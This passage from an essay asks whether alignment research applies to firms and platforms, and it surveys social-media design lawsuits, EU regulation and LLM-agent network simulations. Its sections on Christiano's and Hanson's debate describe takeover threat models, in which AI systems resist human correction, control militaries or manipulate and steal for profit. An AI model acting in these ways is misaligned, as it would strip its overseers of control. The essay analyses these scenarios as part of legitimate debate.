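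The narrow definition of alignment also leaves out much of what people dislike about platforms. In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who had argued with Critch about the production web, defined an AI system as "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. A timer isn't trying to do anything, and while a company arguably is, it does so on behalf of its owner. In the LessWrong thread, Christiano added that even a nice person whom the world should be happy to empower would not be aligned in this strong sense, and he doubted that a system can be aligned with something like "humanity". Anyone who uses "alignment" this way will see Korinek and Balwit's social alignment as a matter for politics.

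Researchers who catch an AI system deceiving them can record the exact situation, change one detail and run it again. A messaging company can experiment on its app in much the same way, by sending three reminders to half its users and five to the rest. But a regulator cannot run the company twice with two different bonus schemes. Some alignment methods may still work on companies, depending on what they require. One commenter described iterated distillation and amplification, a method that applies an idea from institutions to AI. Developers make an AI that imitates a human well, organize many copies of it into a bureaucracy, train a new AI to imitate the bureaucracy, and repeat.

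### How far a company can go against its users

The main reply accepted that the "second species" argument for worrying about AI, which holds that humans could lose out to something more capable than themselves, might at first sight apply about equally well to institutions. But the writer thought institutions posed a smaller risk, because they have to act through people and tend to be weak when they threaten something all those people care about. The writer judged this difference large enough to count as a difference in kind, even before considering any technical facts about AI.

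A messaging company can hide the off switch, choose the default settings and redesign the app overnight, but it can't force anyone to install the app or stop its engineers from resigning. The users' freedom to leave limits the damage, as the reminder example shows. Users' benefit is 9 at three reminders a day, 5 at five and 0 at six. If they have no alternative, they will put up with five, so the company can take away 4 of the 9 units without losing anybody. If a rival offers a benefit of 8, the company has to match it. It would then send four reminders, the number that gets the most opens while keeping the benefit at 8, and users would recover three of the four lost units.

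This limit works only for people who can see the harm and can leave. Someone whose friends all use the app cannot switch to a rival alone, and the victim of a rumor spread on the app may never have installed it. The weakness of institutions is therefore a good reason to think that a messaging company will not wipe out its users, but a much poorer reason to think it treats them well.

Another commenter drew on selectorate theory, a political science theory in which rulers stay in power by giving private rewards to a "winning coalition", the people whose support they need. The commenter concluded that nobody can keep power without growing more corrupt. A platform's coalition might consist of its shareholders and advertisers, in which case it could act against an interest that nearly all its users share and remain strong. A reply distinguished the power to do whatever you want from the power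 that comes from balancing other people's interests well enough to stay nominally in charge. Companies mostly have the second kind, so they can neglect one group but can't act against everyone at once.

In the same thread, one commenter argued that today's superhuman agents are easier to align because they are organizations of humans talking to each other. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective intelligence, the commenter added that organizations surpass individuals only in collective intelligence, whereas AI systems will surpass people in new ways. Someone objected that humans talking to each other already produce severe misalignment, and that YouTube is better than most of its users at selecting "superstimuli", material with an exaggerated pull on attention. The first commenter, who had claimed only that having human parts helps, agreed.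 YouTube is an awkward example for people who want to extend alignment research beyond AI, because learned models select much of what it shows.

Institutions look even better when compared with a hypothetical AI doing the same job. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* proposes that people use AI tools to make societies better at reasoning, coordinating and steering their institutions, instead of aiming for an aligned superintelligence. A commenter on the post argued that the US Federal Reserve basically pursues its goal of maximum employment and stable prices within legal and ethical limits, with occasional mistakes. If someone built an AI that did the same job and behaved as well, the commenter said, people would say its builder had solved alignment. The commenter still thought that institutions might turn out to be harder to align than AI. A central bank with a public mandate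 is also a more favorable example than a company that sells advertising.

Christiano fears that people could lose the ability to correct a mistake. Filan asked him why misaligned AI would be so much worse than a very bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison fair, but asked listeners to imagine ten bad employees for every human. People might then want to take the work back, but nothing else would do it as efficiently, so opting out would be a hard coordination problem. Or the AI systems might be able to stop them, especially since AI would by default be running most of the militaries that mattered. Users of a dominant messaging app also face a coordination problem if they want to leave, but the company that runs it has no military. If a government limits the app to three reminders a day, the company may sue or look for loopholes, but it will probably comply in the end.

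### Agency rents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) questioned whether AI is as exceptional as this. He was responding to Christiano's scenario, in which AI widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, trial and error can show what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Corporations in the scenario deliver value as measured by profit, and eventually they make that profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Later, systems that seek influence become entrenched, and an automated corporation may run off with the money. Apart from this ending, the scenario resembles what critics say about social media.

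Hanson saw this as a principal-agent problem and found no support for the ending in the economics of such problems. The key quantity is agency rent, the extra an agent earns because the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does.

Suppose a shop owner hires a manager for a market stall. A good day brings in 100 and a bad day nothing. A careful manager has a good day 80 percent of the time and a lazy one 40 percent, but being careful takes effort that the manager values at 10. If the owner could watch the manager work, a wage of 10 would buy a careful day's work. The owner sees only the takings, and so offers a bonus b after each good day. On average, the manager gets 0.8b − 10 by being careful and 0.4b by being lazy, so the bonus has to be at least 25 to make being careful worthwhile. Average pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20. Of that, 10 makes up for the manager's effort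 and the other 10 is agency rent. The owner keeps 80 − 20 = 60.

The manager earns a rent because the owner cannot see the manager's effort and can impose only limited punishment. If the owner could pay 15 after a good day and fine the manager 10 after a bad one, the gap would still be 25, so the manager would still take care. Average pay would fall to 10, and the rent would disappear.

The table shows the effects of a more capable manager. Greater skill raises the chance of a good day under careful management to 90 percent. A manager who can also cheat passes off half of the bad days as good ones.

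| Manager | Bonus | Average pay | Agency rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Skilled | 20 | 18 | 8 | 72 |
| Skilled and able to cheat, and the owner knows | 40 | 38 | 28 | 52 |
| Skilled and able to cheat, and the owner does not know | 20 | 14 | 14 | 26 |

An owner who paid no bonus and accepted lazy work would keep 40. In the last row, the manager does better by being lazy and cheating than by being careful, and the owner ends up with less than 40.

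Hanson expects something like the change from the original manager to the skilled one. Economists have found many things that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are unique or can coordinate with each other. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, all else equal. They usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest rents. Hanson would expect rents to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If every sum of money in this example doubled, the rent and the owner's share would both double. He suspected that a twelve-year-old who needed help managing a fortune or a kingdom would do better with smarter agents to choose from. A search for "principal-agent" finds 234,000 papers, so he thought the burden of argument lay with anyone who says that AI is radically different.

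Christiano replied under Hanson's post that the economists' models assume the principal, like the agent, is infinitely smart. He argued that if the principal has ordinary limits, a smarter agent causes the same trouble as a better-informed one, which in the example means moving toward the rows with cheating. He also thought the young monarch's trouble begins when the neighboring kingdom gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child must defer more and more to advisers at home on matters too complex for the child to understand. Hanson replied that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these show no huge extra rents. He asked for concrete models that did show such rents.

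Hanson and Christiano also worried about different quantities. Christiano was concerned with people's share of influence over the future, and his argument did not require rents to be unusually large. He thought rents would make AI systems collectively rich, and that people might become richer too, much as Americans gain from a rising China unless there is a conflict. But people would have a smaller share of influence, and might lose far more if a conflict came.

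### What the economic models leave out

In *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gave historical examples of child monarchs deposed by their advisers. Edward V of England's protector, Richard III, deposed and probably killed him. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya was ten when his main administrator deposed him after a reign of 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists see milder betrayals because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst ones. Hanson's case therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI systems, and Armstrong did not think people could count on that. He added that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. A commenter replied that the relevant question is whether child rulers are deposed more often than adults. Only a higher rate among children would suggest that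 a gap in wisdom makes agents more dangerous, and Armstrong's list of examples could not show whether the rate was higher.

For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature and consulted economists, including some who work on contracts. They concluded that the literature neither contradicts Christiano's scenario nor supports it much. Economists usually assume that courts will enforce a contract, but courts may be unable to do so against a very powerful AI. Economists also seldom study principals who are less capable than their agents, and Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The results are sensitive to such assumptions, so a finding about one kind of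 contract may not hold for another.

The assumption about what the principal knows matters most when the possible harm is catastrophic. In the market-stall example, an owner who knows about the cheating can always stop paying the bonus and keep 40, so hiring the manager never leaves the owner with less than that. An owner who doesn't know about the cheating may end up with less. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write down a model in which a principal, unaware of some harmful way to reach a target, ends up "providing incentives to kill everyone". He suggested that economists may pay this case little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumption. For the same reason, such a model is not evidence about whether real developers will overlook something that terrible.

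Hanson objected that critics can accuse any theory of resting on assumptions. He added that real employers are unaware of many things, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it made agency problems much worse. Carlier and Davidson conceded that the huge gap in awareness in some AI scenarios is unlike past experience, which counts somewhat against those scenarios. Another reader noted that their conclusions depend on not having found certain papers, although they never described how they had searched. Carlier and Davidson also corrected their claim that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring mean agents *will* get some rents, changing it to *could* after a reader pointed to a standard model in which agents get none.

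I find Carlier and Davidson persuasive on the narrow point that economists have mostly studied other situations.

 

### Would tools made for AI help with firms?

Companies mostly meet conditions for oversight that advanced AI may not. Courts can enforce judgments against a company, its executives are not vastly cleverer than the officials who regulate it, and most of the ways it might misbehave are familiar. Economists developed their remedies of monitoring, pay, penalties and competition for agents like this. Alignment researchers look for methods that would still work on an agent that can outwit its overseers. Applying such a method to a company might do no harm, but there is little reason to expect it to work better than existing remedies such as fines.

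Hanson's argument is awkward for people who want to extend alignment research to firms, whether or not they accept it. If they reject it because AI breaks the economists' assumptions, they need to explain why methods designed for AI should suit firms, which mostly satisfy those assumptions. If they accept it and treat AI as an ordinary agent, they can more easily expect alignment methods to carry over, but economists already have methods for firms.

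Their best argument concerns the relation between a platform and its users. A reader of Carlier and Davidson's article suggested describing a firm as an agent and its consumers as the principal. On a platform, this principal is outmatched. The company can compare the behavior of millions of people, while a user sees one screen and may not suspect that the company timed a reminder to bring them back. That user resembles the shop owner who doesn't know about the cheating. The comparison is imperfect, since users of a free app neither hire the company nor pay it. Economists have also studied this imbalance in research on exploitative contracts, but there the capable firm is the principal and the customer who makes mistakes is the agent.

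### A small field and its name

Some people resist a wider definition because they want to protect a small field. Christiano wrote in 2018 that some term needs to refer to the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, to distinguish it from problems such as understanding what humans want or solving philosophy. The term didn't necessarily have to be "alignment". In the exchange with Critch, he also thought that few people were working on that problem. Together these views lead to the worry that the field will be diluted. If alignment comes to include problems with counts of likes and school tests, a student or donor who wants to help with it may support work that does nothing to keep powerful AI under control.

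The wider work has so far drawn few people away from AI alignment. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time people work on a broader approach, which treats AI-assisted institutions, economies, cultures and even the drives within a single AI as things to align. The people it lists hope to turn AI alignment into a mature science, so they would not accept that they are diluting it. One of them, Richard Ngo, is working toward a "scale-free" theory of intelligent agency, one that would hold for agents of any size. If he succeeds, time spent studying companies could also help with AI. But most of the approach concerns institutions that use AI, so it offers little to someone worried about the harm done by a messaging app's forward button.

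A researcher who expects powerful AI within a few decades also has reason to work on AI before institutions. Learning to control such AI could transform people's ability to coordinate and build institutions, which would make today's obstacles a poor guide to future ones. Better institutions may not save people if they fail to control it. This argument is much less persuasive for someone trying to reduce the harm that a messaging app does this year.

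## The case for leaving these harms to law and product design

Someone who wants an app to do less harm this year can sue the company, ask a government to regulate it or press it to redesign the product, all without a theory of alignment. People who favor this approach treat endless scroll, autoplay and like counts as decisions, because people at the company proposed and approved each feature and the company kept it after seeing how it affected usage. They object to the word "misalignment" because it makes these decisions sound like unintended faults, which draws attention away from the people who made them.

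### Who made the decision

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI research for being vague about values. Of the 94 papers it reviewed on making AI systems follow human values, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 91 percent did not specify which group's values were at issue. A company that promises to serve "human values" in general has promised nothing to anyone in particular, so it is hard for any one person to complain that it broke its promise.

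Smart and colleagues also argue that the harms of AI systems follow from basic choices about design, data, computing power and how a developer releases a model, rather than emerging unexpectedly from the system. They cite an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that describing misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps the people who build and sell AI evade accountability.

The survey of papers doesn't test that last argument. Testing it would mean checking whether courts, regulators or reporters treat a company more gently when people call its failures misalignment. The argument is also about AI systems, whose developers can often say truthfully that nobody chose a particular output. A company can't say that about a forward button or a streak, so the argument fits hand-built platforms better than chatbots.

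However, describing these harms as alignment problems need not shield anyone from blame. Korinek and Balwit's story about Mark identifies the man who set the goal, and Kerr blamed the employer who rewarded the wrong thing. Critch's account of agent-agnostic processes is more open to this objection, because punishing one product team achieves little if its replacement would do the same. Even then, a court can make whoever chose the team's bonus explain that choice under oath.

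### How liability changes what a company does

Individuals who sue platforms mostly accuse them of negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose that, in the reminder example, one open is worth as much to the messaging company as one unit of benefit is to its user. If the company dropped the fifth daily reminder, it would lose one open and the user would gain three units, so sending that reminder is negligent. Sending the fourth is not negligent, because the company would lose three opens by dropping it and the user would gain only one unit. A company that had to pay for the harm it negligently caused would therefore stop at four reminders, the number with the highest combined value.

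A large payment may not have this effect. If a court makes the company pay a fixed sum F for what it did last year, its reward next year is 10n − n² − F, which still peaks at five reminders. The payment changes the product only if the company expects to pay again for continuing, or if the court also orders a change. Jurors also don't have the example's exact figures, so they have to work out from testimony and documents what the company gained, what the user lost and what people at the company knew.

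### Suing over design instead of posts

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from legal responsibility for what other people post. If a video on Instagram urges a girl to starve herself, she generally cannot hold Instagram's owner, Meta, liable for the video. Lawyers suing platforms therefore concentrated on design features that the companies had made themselves, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

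In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, defended themselves in Los Angeles for five weeks and often objected that the questions were straying into content.

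In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming KGM. According to Scientific American (2026), the jury faulted the design of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, as well as the failure to warn users about the risks. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

One day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found in a case brought by state prosecutors that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. The penalty was $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. In October, a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate New Mexico case about Facebook users' privacy and Meta's handling of hate speech.

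Meta and Google asked Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl to throw out the KGM verdict or hold a new trial. She refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and Google has also appealed. A higher court may still decide that Section 230 covers some of these claims, which would matter far more to the companies than the $6 million verdict.

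### What the internal documents showed

Unlike researchers, plaintiffs can force a company to hand over relevant documents during the stage of a lawsuit called discovery. EPIC, an American privacy organization, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained this way.

Several documents from the Los Angeles trial concern engagement targets. KGM's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stated a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12 percent in 2016. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), Zuckerberg answered that the company no longer had such goals. Lanier also questioned him about a statement to Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals to increase the time people spent there. Fortune (2026) reported that internal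 documents seemed to contradict that statement.

A 2022 document listed "milestones" for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, a 15 percent increase over three years and much slower than 12 percent in one. In another document, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. The television station KQ2 reported Zuckerberg as saying that Meta now focused on "utility and value", and that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors. Quartz called the argument over whether milestones are goals "semantic trench warfare". When Lanier pressed him on the milestones, Zuckerberg denied trying to maximize time spent in any given month.

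Zuckerberg's explanation matters to the dispute about alignment. If time spent was a proxy for users' benefit, a poor measure may have misled Meta, and a better one might help. If it was a proxy for beating TikTok, it was probably a good one, so the product did what Meta wanted and the complaint is about Meta's aim. A jury in a negligence case does not have to decide which account is true, because a company can fail to take reasonable care either way.

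Instagram's minimum age is 13, but other documents set goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on it, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). A 2020 document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. In the New Mexico case, lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about a company researcher's note that growing evidence suggested Facebook's average effect on well-being was "slightly negative". Zuckerberg replied that this was not the consensus view, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*.

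Lawyers pick the most damaging pages from a very large pile, so these documents are a poor sample of what people at Meta thought. The researcher's note is one employee's reading of the evidence and doesn't settle what Facebook does to people. The written targets are stronger evidence because they show directly what managers wanted to increase, which makes it hard to argue that growth in engagement was an accident.

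### The settlement with the states

In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. They accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks. Less than ten days later, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge signed the agreement the same day. PPC Land (2026) reported that it gave Meta six months to make the required product changes.

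The states valued the settlement at about $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) valued it at about $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas, according to PBS. The Alabama Attorney General called it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that it equals about three months of Meta's profit.

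The required changes apply to users under 18. The table combines Meta's account with the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Feature | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Daily use | A limit of two hours across Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
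| Notifications | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with an exception for direct messages in school hours |
| Long sessions | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | A switch to turn it off, which parents can make the default |
| Personalized feed | The option of a feed without personal recommendations, which parents can make the default |
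| Endless scroll | No change |

The last row is surprising, given how heavily the lawyers in these cases had emphasized endless scroll. In Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, lists endless scroll among the problems that remain.

The strictest terms limit how long and when teenagers use the apps, much as a cap of three would limit the reminders. A cap works whatever the company wants, but it does not change what the company gains from use. Meta still earns more when a teenager uses the full two hours, so its staff still have a reason to make those hours absorbing. If the 2022 milestones are a guide, the limit will not affect most people, because an average of 46 minutes a day on Instagram is well below two hours. However, that average includes adults and hides the heavy users whom the limit is meant to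 help.

The terms on the feed are weaker. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that the alternative feed was a "major missed opportunity", because few people change their default settings and the requirement covers only the home feed. Rosenblat also did not think a chronological feed was the best replacement, since users dislike it, and would rather have let people build their own recommendations from topics and accounts they had explicitly chosen. This is a proposal for product designers, and a court would struggle to write it as an order.

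Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. Meta's own limits would then tighten to one hour per app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another.

This is the problem of the two companies that would both do better by keeping their board meetings, but lose if only one of them does. The settlement offers a way to bind everyone at once. But YouTube and TikTok would have to pay billions of dollars as well as restrict themselves, and they have little reason to accept unless their own lawsuits are likely to cost more. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, interpreted the deal less generously, saying Meta had paid to write the rules for its competitors.

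An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The settlement also ended the public testimony. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, welcomed many of the terms but would have preferred the trial to continue so that people could hear more about what Meta knew and when. Lawsuits are therefore a limited way to expose companies' decisions, because a company can often pay to settle before all the evidence is heard.

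### The cases that remain

The settlement did not cover claims by individuals and school districts, thousands of which are pending in state and federal courts. Judges and lawyers try a few as test cases to show both sides what the others might be worth. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion, so even one small verdict can change how they bargain.

Most of the test cases since March have ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with all the companies. The second trial in Los Angeles was to cover claims by two plaintiffs, S.J., 16, and K.D.B., 18, who said they had started on YouTube as early as age three and on the other platforms at around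 nine. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on October 30, two days after jury selection began, which left Snap as the only defendant.

### Design claims and free speech

Techdirt's main reply to all these cases is that claims about design are really claims about content. An endless feed of wet cement videos would keep nobody awake. If the feed harms people only because of what is in it, then suing over endless scrolling is a way around Section 230, and a court that orders a change to the scrolling is interfering with speech.

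Content and design can both be necessary causes of a harm, even though the reply is right that scrolling does little harm without something to scroll through. A plaintiff could accept that the videos mattered and still argue that she would have stopped at midnight if the feed had ended. The strength of the reply depends on the feature. A notification at three in the morning can wake a child whatever it contains, and a like count is Meta's own addition to a post. Ranking is close to editing, because the company chooses which posts to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated that kind of selection as protected expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

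American law may be easier to apply to a hand-built feature than to a learned model. That helps people who want courts to deal with harms that don't depend on AI, but it helps less when a scrolling feature and a ranking model cause the harm together.

A settlement avoids most of these constitutional questions because Meta agreed to the terms. Critics quoted by Jackson say that the states won changes that judges would have struck down if a statute had required them. Companies have challenged state laws with similar requirements, with mixed results so far. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found several of the changes reasonable but worried about their side effects. To treat teenagers differently, Meta has to work out who is a teenager, which means collecting more data on everyone. Ruane also feared that a duty to keep sexual content from minors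 could lead governments to censor material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

### What a jury can establish about cause

Meta responded to the verdicts by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app, ABC News reported. That may be true of teenagers in general, but it doesn't show that the jury was wrong about KGM. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Jurors can therefore hold one company responsible for its part in an illness even if they believe that family, school and other apps also contributed.

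The verdict is equally weak evidence against Meta's general claim. A jury hears about one person, and a plaintiff in a California civil case needs to convince only nine of twelve jurors that their account is more likely than not.

An invented example shows how a feature can harm many people even when it is hard to prove that it harmed any particular one. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed without endless scroll and 150 with it, and that the feature never prevents depression in anyone. It then causes 50 extra cases, which is a serious harm. But without other evidence, the chance that the feature caused the depression of any one of the 150 is 50/150, or one in three. Every one of them could lose in court, because on statistics alone, a plaintiff in this example would win only if the feature more than doubled the risk.

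Personal evidence can raise those odds, for instance if a plaintiff's sleep and mood were normal until she began using an app every night. A single plaintiff can therefore win even when the average effect is small or most users come to no harm. Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. A jury could accept that evidence and still find for KGM, who by her own account was not a moderate user.

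The jury also didn't have to separate the effects of the features. KGM used Instagram and YouTube with endless feeds, autoplay and learned recommendations all running together, so the verdict can't show whether she would have been well with the same endless scroll but a chronological feed. To separate these effects, researchers need experiments on scrolling, likes and well-being in which they change one thing at a time.

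The settlements are even weaker evidence. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because it fears what a witness will say, or because ten years of trials would cost more. The test cases are also not a random sample of users, since lawyers choose whom to represent and the companies choose which cases to settle. But the trials have clearly established who set the targets and what some people at Meta had read about the risks.

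### Europe's action on addictive design

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Regulators therefore don't have to connect one person's illness to one feature. A platform can break the law by failing to look for a risk, even if nobody can identify a victim. In the depression example, a regulator could act on the 50 extra cases without knowing which cases those were.

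In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke EU law, partly because infinite scroll keeps rewarding users with new videos and can put them on "autopilot". TikTok called the finding "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On July 10 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations.

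The Commission wants more from Meta than the American states obtained. It thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks and base its recommendations less on engagement. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic move.

The Commission issued its most recent provisional findings on November 6, about TikTok's "For You" feed. It found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommendations lead people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as weight loss or sadness. The Commission also considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

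These findings are preliminary and carry no penalty yet. The companies can reply before the Commission decides, and it can then fine them up to 6 percent of annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. The process is slow, and a product team can change a feed many times before the Commission reaches a preliminary view. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024, according to PPC Land (2026), and took more than two years to reach that stage.

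In November the Commission also asked TikTok to stop basing "For You" recommendations on viewing time and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. A regulator can require this change in what the feed optimizes without any theory of alignment. TikTok's engineers would still have to decide which signals count as a stated preference, how much weight to give each one, and how to handle a user who asks for fewer weight-loss videos but watches every one that appears.

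## Do the harms remain when algorithmic ranking is switched off?

The feed terms in Meta's settlement and the European Commission's requests to TikTok are both based on the assumption that ranking causes much of the harm. If it does, many of the problems with platforms are AI problems, and even researchers who think alignment should cover only AI would have reason to work on them. If the harm remains without learned ranking, the cause must be the platform's buttons, its business model or its users.

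Most of the evidence concerns two harms. One is affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other political party, not disagreement about issues. The other is unequal attention, where a few accounts reach huge audiences and most reach almost nobody. Researchers have studied both in simulations, where they control everything but the users are programs, and in field experiments on real users, where they can change only a small fraction of the feeds.

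### Five hundred simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small social network of 500 users, each simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user's persona took traits such as age, income, religion and party from a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The model added an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline or repost something from a feed of ten posts. Users could also follow each other, gradually forming a network of followers.

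Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times and measured how far users kept to their own party with the E-I index, short for external-internal:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of follows that cross party lines and I is the number that stay within a party. The index is −1 if everyone follows only their own side, and about 0 if members of two equal-sized parties follow people at random. The average over the five runs was −0.84, which means 8 percent of follows crossed party lines.

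They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. For followers, it is half the average gap between two users picked at random, divided by the average number of followers. If five users have 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 followers, the average is 2 and the average gap is 2.56 (counting the times when the same user is picked twice), so the Gini coefficient is 1.28/2, or 0.64. In the simulation it was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90 percent of the reposts.

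More partisan users also had slightly more influence. Partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with a user's number of followers and 0.09 with reposts, so it accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in each (the correlation squared). The link nearly disappeared in one of the five runs. Larooij and Törnberg call the effect modest, and it is too small to strongly support the claim that extremists take over.

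They concluded that all three problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization", but their description of the feed contradicts this. Five of the ten posts came from accounts the user followed and five came from strangers, and the program favored posts that already had many reposts. The program used no learned model, so the simulation does show that these problems can arise without machine learning. But ranking by popularity rewards engagement much as a learned model would.

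### What a chronological feed changed

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes. In one, the five posts from strangers were the newest ones, which is a fairer test of a feed without ranking. Another used a form of bridging ranking, which favors posts that people on opposing sides find worthwhile. Their version picked posts that a Google classifier scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. The table gives averages over five runs.

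| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Reposts of the most-reposted post | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Chronological order | 56 | 57 | Partisan users gained more influence |
| Favor posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No measurable effect on party segregation |
| Favor posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Bridging ranking | 168 | 180 | E-I index of −0.74; partisan users lost influence; attention slightly more unequal overall |
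| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting |
| Hide user biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Chronological order lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Chance alone would produce some inequality. Users had 6.9 followers on average and posts had 1.1 reposts, and distributing the same numbers of follows and reposts at random would have given Gini coefficients of about 0.21 and 0.50. In both cases, chronological order removed roughly half of the inequality beyond what chance would produce. The other half arose even without algorithmic ranking, because a repost shows the author to new people, some of whom follow, and the author's next post then starts with a bigger audience.

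Party segregation did not decrease at all, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is bland. They made each change more drastic than a company plausibly would, to see the most it could achieve.

### Users who were told to hate

Later work, some of it Törnberg's own, has cast doubt on the finding about segregation. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) asked how much of the segregation came from the personas, which contain statements such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020" and lists of people and groups that the user loves or hates. A survey respondent who gives the Republican Party 5 points out of 100 becomes an agent that is always instructed to hate Republicans, even if the respondent rarely thinks about politics.

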